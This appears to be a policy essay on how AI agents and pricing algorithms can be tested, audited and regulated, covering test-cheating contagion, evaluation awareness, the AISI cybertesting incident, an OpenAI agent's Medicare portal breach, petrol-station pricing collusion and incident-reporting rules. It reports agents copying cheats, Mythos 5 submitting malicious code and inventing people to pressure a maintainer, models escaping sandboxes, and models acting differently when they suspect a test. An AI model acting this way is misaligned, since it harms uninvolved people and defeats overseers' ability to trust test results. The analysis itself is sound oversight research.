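Small details of the setting affected how often agents cheated. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not told this. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, and 82% did if it was marked as accepted.

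Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each network, one planted agent always cheated, and each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The rate of cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% of the time for other agents. But when the networks were given a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

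These rates come from one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but another 2026 study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

Examiners can test agents together, and Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see other agents' graded work. But examiners cannot try every combination. With 20 models to choose from, a team of four can have 8,855 different line-ups if models can be repeated, even before anybody changes the instructions. Lee's experiment with language-model sellers showed that examiners also cannot infer how mixed groups will behave from the results for uniform groups. They can deliberately choose a harsh setting, such as one where a model sees another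 agent cheat and have its work accepted. A model that still follows the rules there gives more reassurance than one that follows them when tested alone, but this method covers only the bad influences that examiners think to include.

### Behaving well for the examiner

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted fitting about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. The software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by measuring emissions while the cars were being driven.

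Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately. A language model might learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, if it can recognise a test and its training mostly rewarded good behaviour in test-like situations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered this problem when it investigated an incident in its own laboratory.

In July 2026 AISI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with internet access and without the developers' safety filters. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents went beyond the intended scope in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project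 and invented people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

In October AISI published a replay of the incident, with every outside system simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also reports how eight models behaved in 100 new scenarios of the same general kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an uninvolved third party in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or fewer, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

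The low scores are hard to interpret. When GPT-5.5 held back, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack where attacking was easier. Anthropic's newer models mostly gave better reasons, namely that the attack was out of scope or harmful, but they also suspected much more often that the task was a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards, it identified the purpose 45% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell how much of the newer models' better scores comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

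A model's suspicions about a test can bias the result in either direction. The model may behave better than it would in use if it recognises that its conduct is being tested, but worse if it merely believes its surroundings are fake, because it then expects no real victim. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the correct statement that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% figure may overstate what it would do on the real internet.

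Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for watching it. In the replay of the original incident, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it kept attacking in every run. Only after the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack did it stop in all but 3 of 25 runs.

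A model may also act on a suspicion that it is being tested without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Interpretability tools can help detect this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used such tools on audits of its later model Mythos 5.2 and found that an internal sense of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic has not reported whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. A regulator would need to know both before adjusting a test score.

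Some researchers think these incidents are weak evidence about ordinary use. Stokel-Walker quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who emphasises the human decisions behind them: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, takes them more seriously because agents from several developers repeatedly used methods that nobody had authorised. Mitchell is right that a hacking test with the filters off is a poor guide to how often a shopping agent will misbehave. But Hobbhahn's concern still holds, because the agents went outside the task they had been given, in some runs even when they could have completed it as intended.

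Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believed it was in a simulation. Agents doing real work sometimes believe this too. OpenAI found this belief in 0.76% of its models' internal working traffic, and in July Mythos 5 wrongly treated a real person as part of the exercise. An examiner therefore learns more when a model fails than when it passes, an asymmetry much like Dijkstra's.

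### How soon an audit expires

A correct test result can also go out of date. Many firms rent a language model that they access online by name, and the provider decides which model that name refers to. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated one audit three times over 13 months to find out how long its results lasted. In the audit, models decided whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, based on a fixed pitch and a founder whose name and university varied.

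Facchini audited four models in September 2025. A year later, the providers had retired two of them and withdrawn another from the service Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's gpt-4.1 was still available under the same name, and its pattern of bias had changed. The extra money it gave founders from elite universities had fallen from about €17,000 to €13,000, and an advantage for French names had disappeared. Together, the nine effects had changed by more than chance would easily explain, though no single effect had under the strictest test. Facchini cannot say why, because there is no record of which model produced the 2025 responses.

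The replacement models differed more. DeepSeek's old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave them about €30,000 more when it invested. In its successor, the gap in the amount had shrunk to about €9,000 but the gap in how often founders were funded had grown to 33 percentage points, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

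New York City accepts an audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. The providers Facchini examined say they give between zero and six months' notice of a change. In the two cases where Facchini could compare the stated period with the actual one, the provider gave three months instead of six. In October 2026 Google began redirecting requests for one model to a newer one under the old name, and announced it in a changelog. If a shop had tested a pricing program built on the old model, nothing in the program's replies would have shown that the model had changed.

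Some findings held across models. For example, founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 audits, so Facchini suggests auditing a provider's whole family of models for shared biases. That seems less promising for harmful strategies, which can differ sharply within a family. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to attack in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%.

Facchini repeated each 2026 model's audit only once, five weeks later. Between the two audits, the elite premium in one Claude model almost doubled in euros, although the model's name stayed the same. Facchini cannot tell whether the model changed or its results vary that much between runs. If they vary that much, even a recent audit gives only a rough prediction of the premium.

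### Staged release, sandboxes and repeated tests

In a staged release, a firm gives a new program to a small share of customers before everyone else. Suppose a program would harm one customer in 2,000. A thousand laboratory tests would have only a 39% chance of producing the harm at least once. Releasing the program to 10,000 of a million customers would almost certainly harm at least one. It would harm about five on average, compared with about 500 in a full release. A staged release also tests the program under real conditions, so it doesn't need a convincing simulation.

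Results from a small share of customers can mislead. A pricing program running in one town may compete with rivals that have not yet adapted to it, and learned collusion may take months to appear. In Vaid's networks, a trial that stopped after the first round would have recorded 11% instead of 30%. A longer first stage gives a better prediction but delays a useful program for most customers.

A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to stop a program from causing harm outside it, and some risky tests would be indefensible without one. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, and AISI's hacking tests no longer include internet access as standard. Sandboxes sometimes fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases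 in which Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the open internet and they broke into real systems. Tighter isolation makes a test safer, but it may also make the environment look less real, which would make the result a weaker predictor of behaviour in use.

Repeating a test after a change helps keep its results up to date. Facchini proposes auditing the model again whenever it changes and recording in every response which model produced it. Without that record, a firm may not know that a new audit is due, so it also needs to monitor the system in use, as the AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

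Repeated testing costs money and also lets a developer keep adjusting a program until it passes. Suppose a test wrongly passes a harmful program 10% of the time. If a developer submits 20 different harmful versions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one will pass is about 88%. Examiners can reduce this risk by changing the test cases, keeping some secret and counting failed attempts as evidence.

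### Systems narrow enough to verify

For some programs, a mathematical proof can replace testing on sample inputs. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford analysed small neural networks, each with five inputs and 300 units, designed to steer drones away from collisions. They proved, for example, that one network would always advise a strong right turn when another aircraft was near and approaching from the left. The proof covered every input in that range, including those nobody had tried. Some of their other checks ran out of time, even on networks this small.

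A firm can also use a program it can verify to constrain one it cannot. A few lines of ordinary code that block any price above £10 guarantee that customers never pay more, whatever the network computes. High-frequency traders did something similar when they used machine learning to predict prices and hand-written code to place orders.

A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. The coin-toss shop never charges more than £10, so it would satisfy that guarantee and still keep prices high. Proving that a program will not collude is harder than proving that it will turn right, because collusion depends on two programs and a proof about one must assume something about the other. Nisan and Zerah's theorem assumes that sellers avoid consistently beaten prices, and it does not cover programs that plan ahead. A regulator could reasonably insist on proof for a narrow task where failure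 would be severe, such as limiting the size of a trading program's orders. It could not insist on proof for an agent that shops, books and pays, because nobody can write down everything such an agent must not do.

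## Can the harm be measured and traced to an algorithm?

Researchers know the competitive price in a market they simulate, but nobody knows it in a real market. The harm from a pricing program is the difference between what customers paid and what they would have paid without the program, and an investigator can observe only what they paid.

Suppose a petrol station installs a pricing program, and its price then rises from €1.40 to €1.46 a litre. If the wholesale price rose by four cents over the same months, the station's margin grew by two cents. The program may have caused that, or a nearby competitor may have closed. Comparing the station with others that have no program removes influences common to all of them, but it isolates the program's effect only if their margins would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If stations buy the software when they expect tougher competition,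 the comparison will understate its effect.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change almost immediately. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these reports in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study how pricing software affected margins from 2016 to 2018. They had prices for about 16,000 stations but did not know which ones used the software, because retailers and software companies keep that secret.

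They therefore inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, list the signs in a summary with the same title: how many times a day a station changed its prices, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how it responded to crude oil prices and local weather. A station counted as an adopter if its sharpest changes on at least two of these measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software became widely available, according to the trade press.

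This evidence is circumstantial. An earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), mentions that a trade magazine named the Danish company a2i Systems as a supplier in Germany, but a2i told the researchers it had never operated there.

Adopters also tended to be in denser areas with more competitors, and a simple comparison in the 2021 version found almost no effect on margins. To separate the software's effect from that of the stations' circumstances, the researchers used the share of a brand's other stations that had adopted as an instrumental variable. A headquarters that supports the software makes each of its stations more likely to adopt it, for reasons unrelated to local conditions. The estimates would be misleading if headquarters changed something else that affected margins at the same time, such as its pricing instructions.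 When the researchers used local broadband quality as the instrument instead, they got similar but somewhat larger estimates.

In the published version, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and by almost 40% compared with markets where none had. The 2021 version gives more detail on postcodes with exactly two stations, where the average margin without the software was 8.4 cents a litre:

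| Adoption in a two-station market | Change in margin, cents per litre | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| One station | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Both, whole period | 3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |
| Both, first six months | 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 |
| Both, months 7 to 12 | 1.2 | 0.0 to 2.4 |
| Both, after a year | 3.9 | 0.4 to 7.4 |

The average price rose by four cents a litre when both stations adopted, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. The ranges are wide because only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets had two adopters.

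The delay of about a year fits the idea that the programs had to learn not to undercut each other. The stations' behaviour also fits this explanation. Once both stations in a market had adopted the programs, a station was 18 percentage points more likely to answer a rival's price cut with its own within five minutes, but no more likely to follow an increase. In markets without adopters, the station that was usually more expensive became the cheaper one on about three days in 30. This almost never happened where both had adopted.

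### Other explanations for the higher margins

Software that forecasts demand or wholesale prices better would raise margins without any collusion. It should also do so for a station with no competitors, but the published study found a much smaller effect at those stations. The 2021 figures were less conclusive because the estimate for lone stations was 0.3 cents, with a range of roughly −0.7 to 1.3, which includes the 0.9 cents found for stations with competitors. The comparison between markets where one of two rivals adopted the software and markets where both did is more persuasive, since a better forecast should help a station whether or not its rival uses the software too.

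Margins might also have been high because the programs were bad at competing, for instance if they experimented too little to discover that cutting prices would increase profits. Margins should then have started high and perhaps fallen as the programs learned, but they rose instead. The economists Brown and MacKay offer another explanation, in which a seller with faster pricing technology than its rival can raise both sellers' prices without colluding. That effect should be largest when only one station has the software, but Assad and colleagues found no increase in margins in those markets. To check whether a price-matching guarantee that Shell introduced in 2015 was responsible, they left out markets with Shell stations, and the main results did not change.

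The study cannot rule out that rival stations bought the same pricing program from one supplier. If that program combined their private data, the case would resemble the hub-and-spoke arrangements that existing law may already cover. If each station's program learned separately, there may have been no offence, but the prices could look the same. An average over 100 markets is also not enough to convict anyone, because margins may have doubled in some markets and stayed flat in others. The researchers say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

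People may also interfere with the programs. In the laboratory experiment *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants chose whether to use a pricing algorithm, and between 45% and 86% did. The paper found only limited evidence that this promoted collusion, partly because participants kept overriding the algorithm and undercutting its prices. Overriding may be less common at petrol stations, where one supplier says 80% to 90% of owners don't change the program's default operation.

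The German market has changed since 2018. In March 2026, after oil prices jumped, the economics ministry proposed letting petrol stations raise prices only once a day but cut them at any time, according to Siemroth (2026). DICE, a competition research institute in Düsseldorf, estimates that margins rose after the reform, especially in the south. Anyone repeating the study with current data would have to separate the effect of this rule from the effect of the software.

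### Errors in the regret audit

The calibrated-regret audit doesn't need a comparison group, but an overcharging seller can pass it if the auditor doesn't know the seller's costs, as with the café. This happened in a simulation Hartline describes, where Q-learning sellers settled on high prices that would have been competitive if their costs had been higher.

The demand formula in Calvano and colleagues' simulated market gives an idea of how large this error can be. A unit costs 1 to make, and the competitive price is about 1.47. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78. That price would be the most profitable reply to the rival's 1.78 if a unit cost 1.35, so an auditor who cannot rule out a cost of 1.35 has to pass both sellers. If the auditor could show that the cost was at most 1.10, the sellers could charge no more than about 1.56 without showing some regret. Good cost data removes most of the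 error, at least in this market. Such data is easier to get for petrol, which has published wholesale prices, than for an online shop that spreads the cost of warehouses and returns over thousands of products.

A seller can also pass the audit by pretending to know less than it does. Suppose a hotel knows that next week will be quiet but keeps its usual price. The audit uses only the information that a seller's price changes reveal, so the forecast would not count against the hotel. Hartline and colleagues accept both gaps because regulators already face them with human sellers and cannot know what anyone is thinking.

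The audit could also fail an honest seller, because it assumes costs stay fixed. If a station's wholesale price rises by 30 cents and the station raises its own price to match, any single cost that fits the old prices will make the new ones look too high. The auditor could examine the two periods separately, but would then have less data for each.

### Copies of one model that bid alike

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a test that uses only one firm's prices cannot detect coordination that consists entirely of how several firms' bids move together. Firms that use the same language model might produce a little of this coordination unintentionally, so the researchers measured how similarly such models bid.

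Researchers deployed 20 models from 19 developers in a simulated auction, each under three different prompts. They removed the part of each bid that the observable details of an order could explain, then measured how closely the remainders moved together, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Two deployments of the same model scored 0.053 on average (95% range 0.030 to 0.078), compared with 0.0001 for deployments of different models.

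The shared model seems to matter, but the link of 0.053 is weak, equivalent to about 0.3% of the variation in the remaining bids. The link ranged from 0.17 to slightly below zero depending on the developer, and it weakened when the researchers made the models' output more random.

The scores also depended on how much the auditor knew. When the auditor had only two of the six order details, the same-model score doubled to 0.110 and the score for different models rose to 0.023. An auditor with poor data would mistake ordinary reactions to the same market for a connection between bidders. In the real auction data the researchers examined, lawful bidders' bids often moved together far more closely than this, partly because one company may bid under several names. Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market, since regulators cannot reliably tell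 a conspiracy from one company with several identities.

### Learned strategies as graphs

An authority that can test the programs directly may not need data on costs or past prices. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, propose a method that requires only a frozen copy of each seller's program and its response to every possible situation. The auditor draws each situation as a point, with an arrow to the situation that the programs' responses would produce next. Following the arrows from any point eventually leads to the prices at which the sellers settle.

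With two sellers and three prices, there are nine points, one for each pair of prices. In a competitive example, all nine lead directly to both sellers charging the low price. In a collusive one, the sellers settle on the high price, but seven of the nine points lead first to both charging the low price, which is the punishment, and then back to the high price. The method therefore searches for a single point that many routes pass through, and for settled prices that few points lead to directly.

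The researchers tested these two measures on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning sellers with 15 prices each. The profit gain, the measure of collusion that Calvano and colleagues used, had a correlation of 0.67 with the strength of the bottleneck and, as expected, −0.67 with the number of direct routes. Each of the two measures accounts for about 45% of the variation in collusion, enough to help choose whom to investigate but too little to decide a case. The correlations were similar when the researchers added pairs of sellers that had not trained together, most of which did not collude. Among sellers that put very little weight on future profit, and so hardly colluded, the two measures were almost unrelated to the profit gain.

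Eschenbaum and Meylahn give no cutoff separating collusion from competition, so nobody can yet say how often the method would flag honest sellers. A harmless operational limit might also create a bottleneck. The method misses sellers that punish a price cut forever, because the arrows from the punishment never lead back to the high price. It also applies only to programs that always respond the same way in the same situation, which excludes the coin-toss shop.

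The number of questions grows from 225 for two sellers with a memory of one round to about 2.6 billion for four sellers with a memory of two. The authority would also have to verify that the copy it tests is the program the firm actually uses.

### What moved a share price

Causation is harder to prove in trading. Suppose a program buys 10,000 shares and the price rises by three cents in the next minute. The purchase may have pushed the price up, or the program may have bought because it predicted the rise. The trading record would show a purchase followed by a rise in either case.

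Replaying a minute of trading without an algorithm's purchase can't show how much harm the purchase caused, because some of the later orders in the exchange's records were reactions to it, and the records don't show what those traders would have done otherwise. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The regulators' report that autumn emphasised one fund company's sale of 75,000 futures contracts, using a program that sold faster as trading volume rose. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, whose spoofing they said had contributed to the crash. Economists still disagree about how much the sale and the spoofing each contributed.

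An investigator can establish an average effect more easily than the cause of one price movement. If a program traded at random times, the investigator could compare the minutes when it traded with the minutes when it did not. Suppose the price typically moves about five cents a minute in either direction, and the program's orders add one cent. The investigator would need roughly 200 minutes of each kind to distinguish the effect from noise. But a program that changes its strategy after every 50 orders never produces 200 examples of the same behaviour. Combining the data from four strategies would give their average effect, which could hide the harmful one.

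Saving copies of the program helps only partly. Eschenbaum and Meylahn note that a snapshot of an adapting program omits what it learns afterwards, so a copy from March is poor evidence of what the program did in June. Even if the firm saved every version, the June version would have learned from the market's reactions to the March trades, and so would other firms' programs. To work out what prices would have been without those trades, an investigator would have to rerun three months of learning by all the programs.

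A serious drawback of replacing scienter with a test of harm is that prosecutors in US spoofing cases would have to prove that the orders moved the price, which they don't have to do now. A legislature could ask instead whether the conduct was likely to move the price, which an expert could test by running the saved version of the algorithm in a simulated market. A court awarding compensation would still have to measure the loss.

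### Prices, logs and the algorithm itself

Each kind of evidence leaves a different gap:

| Evidence | What a regulator can learn from it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Prices alone | Whether prices rose where sellers seem to have adopted software, and how fast rivals matched cuts | Which program set a price, and how it would have responded to other prices |
| One seller's logs of prices, their probabilities and sales | Roughly what the seller would have earned at other prices | The seller's true costs, and whether its prices moved together with a rival's |
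| Frozen copies of the programs | How the programs respond in situations that never arose | Whether customers paid too much, and what the programs learned later |

A regulator can often collect price data without the firms' help, sometimes years later. Logs and old versions of a program exist only if somebody required the firm to keep them beforehand. A sensible investigator would probably start with prices, because they are easy to screen, and demand logs and copies of the programs only in markets that look suspicious. But few markets have a price record as complete as Germany's, which includes every price change.

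Clark and Ershov recommend a census of the pricing software that petrol stations use. It would replace the guesswork about adoption in their own study and show which rivals use the same program. Stations would have to report the supplier's name and the date of each software change, because without the date nobody could compare margins before and after the change.

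## Can harm be caught and undone in time?

A faulty trading program can lose hundreds of millions of dollars in an hour, while the higher margins at German petrol stations took about a year to appear. A regulator with a year to notice a problem can often wait for evidence, as long as somebody can still repair the damage.

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, an economic analysis that appeared in a law journal in 1984, asks when the threat of paying for harm is enough and when the state should regulate in advance. The answer depends on whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk. The cost of running each system also matters. The first two conditions combine into one sum:

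expected bill = chance of harm × chance of a successful claim × the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets

Suppose a firm's program has a 10% chance of causing £50 million of harm. The firm has £20 million, and victims would win compensation one time in four. The expected harm is £5 million, but the firm expects to pay only £500,000, so it will skip many precautions that would prevent more harm than they cost.

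By contrast, a regulator that cannot tell dangerous firms from safe ones has to require the same of both, which is too little for the dangerous firms and too much for the safe ones. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concludes that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. In that model, the regulator sets a modest minimum for everyone, and liability pushes the riskier firms to do more.

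### Overcharges that firms can repay

If a petrol station sells three million litres a year at four cents a litre too much, it takes an extra €120,000 a year from its customers. It can usually pay that back because it received the money. This favours liability, as does the fact that the station knows its own costs better than any regulator does.

The weak point is that drivers may not claim. A driver who buys 1,000 litres a year loses €40 annually and will not hire a lawyer over it. A competition authority or a group action can claim for all 3,000 drivers at once. If that takes two years, the station owes €240,000 plus interest, and the delay has done little lasting damage.

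Repayment does miss some people. In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, about a fifth of potential customers stop buying when the price rises from the competitive to the monopoly level, so they have no purchase to claim for. Customers who do buy can't claim either if the law permits the overcharge, as US law does when two programs learn separately to keep prices up. These gaps are reasons to change what firms are liable for, but weak reasons to make every shop test its pricing program before using it. For overcharges, the main thing to require in advance is good records.

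### Losses within minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a software error, not a learned strategy. Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight servers, and the eighth still held an old function that kept sending orders without registering that they had already been filled. Knight made some four million trades in 154 stocks before it stopped the system.

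The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alarms and nobody acted on them. During the emergency, Knight's engineers made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. A program that had learned a harmful strategy could trade just as fast, and its owners would probably be at least as confused about the cause.

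Little of this could be undone. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight survived the week because investors put in about $400 million. Liability could hardly have given Knight a stronger reason to be careful, because Knight itself bore the loss and nearly collapsed. This suggests that incentives alone are weak protection against a loss of $10 million a minute, though one failure does not prove them useless, since firms that respond to them well stay out of the news.

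The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was faster still. A widely traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index fell more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and the contract's price steadied and began to recover.

Exchanges later cancelled about 20,000 trades, but only those at prices more than 60% away from the level just before the worst of the fall. An investor whose $40 shares had sold for $17 did not get them back and so lost $23 a share, even if the price was back near $40 within the hour.

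Shavell's conditions mostly favour acting in advance here. A crash can cause more harm than whoever set it off could pay for. Navinder Sarao, whose spoofing prosecutors linked to the crash, traded from his parents' house and could not have compensated a whole market. A claim for damages is also unlikely to succeed while economists disagree about the cause. An exchange knows more than any single trader about the risk that many programs will sell at once, because it receives everyone's orders.

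### Automatic cut-offs and false alarms

American exchanges now pause trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price stays for 15 seconds at a limit, usually 5% from its recent average. EU rules require trading firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Neither measure requires anyone to understand the strategy behind the orders.

A cut-off is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of its false alarms. Suppose a five-minute pause costs a trading firm $20,000 in lost business. A program losing money as fast as Knight's would lose about $50 million in that time, so the cut-off would pay for itself even if only one alarm in 2,500 were genuine.

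The calculation is very different for the petrol station. Suspending its pricing program for a month would prevent €10,000 of overcharging if the suspicion was correct. If the suspension cost the station €2,000, at least one alarm in five would have to be genuine for suspensions to be worthwhile. The case for suspension is weaker still because the station could repay the €10,000 later. A suspension power still makes sense for pricing programs, but an official should look at the evidence before using it.

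A safeguard that triggers too easily can also worsen the panic it is meant to stop. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on the first trading day of the year. Three days later it closed within half an hour of opening, and many observers blamed investors who had rushed to sell before the rule could stop them. The authorities dropped the rule that evening.

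Cut-offs also miss slow harm. A trader that nudges a benchmark by three cents with ordinary-looking purchases would not come near a 5% limit.

### The Medicare portal breach

Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reports that in June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model received a research question about government spending per person on skin medicines in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was in internal training and evaluation and lacked the full safeguards of the public products. OpenAI intended it to use published statistics. When it had trouble finding them, it found a way into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia, ran commands there, and retrieved internal files.

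Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and messages that the Australian government released to parliament:

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
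| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face intrusion in July prompted it to review earlier activity across billions of agent runs. It then sent its warning to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

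The direct harm seems to have been small, since OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records. If it had copied them, compensation could not have made them private again.

OpenAI could easily have paid for this breach. Shavell's test also depends on whether anyone would have made a claim, which is less certain because Services Australia learned of the intrusion from OpenAI, the company responsible. If OpenAI had not reviewed its past activity, or had kept quiet, there might never have been a claim. In September, the Australian government was still seeking advice on whether anyone had committed an offence.

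It is also less clear than usual who knew more about the risk. OpenAI knew far more about its model than any regulator did, but for nearly eight weeks it did not know what the model had done. Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the fact becomes ineffective at managing risk when AI acts autonomously. Ax Sharma, a security researcher quoted by Coker, similarly argues that if one of the best-resourced AI companies cannot follow its own agents in real time, other businesses should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring.

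Late detection also means that warnings are missed. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. Prompt discovery of the June intrusion would have given OpenAI another warning.

It is therefore better to guard against breaches of this kind before the agent runs, above all by limiting what it can reach. For example, an agent looking for public statistics could work from saved copies of public pages, though this would make some research tasks harder. OpenAI says it has since added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring.

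### Reporting deadlines

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a general deadline of 72 hours.

If similar deadlines had applied to the Australian breach and run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August under California's deadline and by 15 August under New York's. It sent its email on 10 September. New York's deadline would have cut the total delay from 83 days to 57. It would not have shortened the 54 days before the breach was discovered, because the deadline starts only at discovery.

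The breach would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53, because the law's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk. New York's definition is similar. Both laws also require reports to go to state officials, who would then have had to tell Australia. A duty to warn the owner of the affected system would have been more useful, and it would need a much lower threshold.

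Very short deadlines also have a drawback, because first reports are often wrong. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. Eighteen days later, its public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The email followed four weeks of preparation, so haste did not cause the error. An earlier warning, corrected later, would have served the agency better, because it could have started fixing the security hole in August.

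### A wait before one model helps build the next

Some AI company leaders worry that if a new model helps to build its successor, which then helps to build the next, a fault in the first could spread before anyone finds it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a legal speed limit. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the details. Developers could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

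annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how a somewhat broader version could work. The developer would file a fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor, which would start the clock, and could use the model only for safety testing until the time was up. To stop developers from avoiding the wait through many small steps, the rule would compare each model with the last one to have completed its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named model early, for instance to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage.

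Critics mostly object that the wait is too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that waiting 60 days per model would delay superintelligence by about four months, because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei had hoped that pacing might give an extra year or two. Lifland's estimates are similar to Gould and Bostock's. He estimates that full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses how uncertain the figures are.

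Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and says the driver should stop instead. Lifland also prefers a pause, followed by an international agreement. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

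The objection about length is convincing if the wait is meant to give safety research extra years, but it matters less if the aim is to inspect each model before its work shapes the next one. The wait then has to be longer than the time it takes to find a serious fault. Fourteen days looks too short, given that OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach. Sixty days would barely have been enough, and annawang expects more capable models to have problems that take longer to surface.

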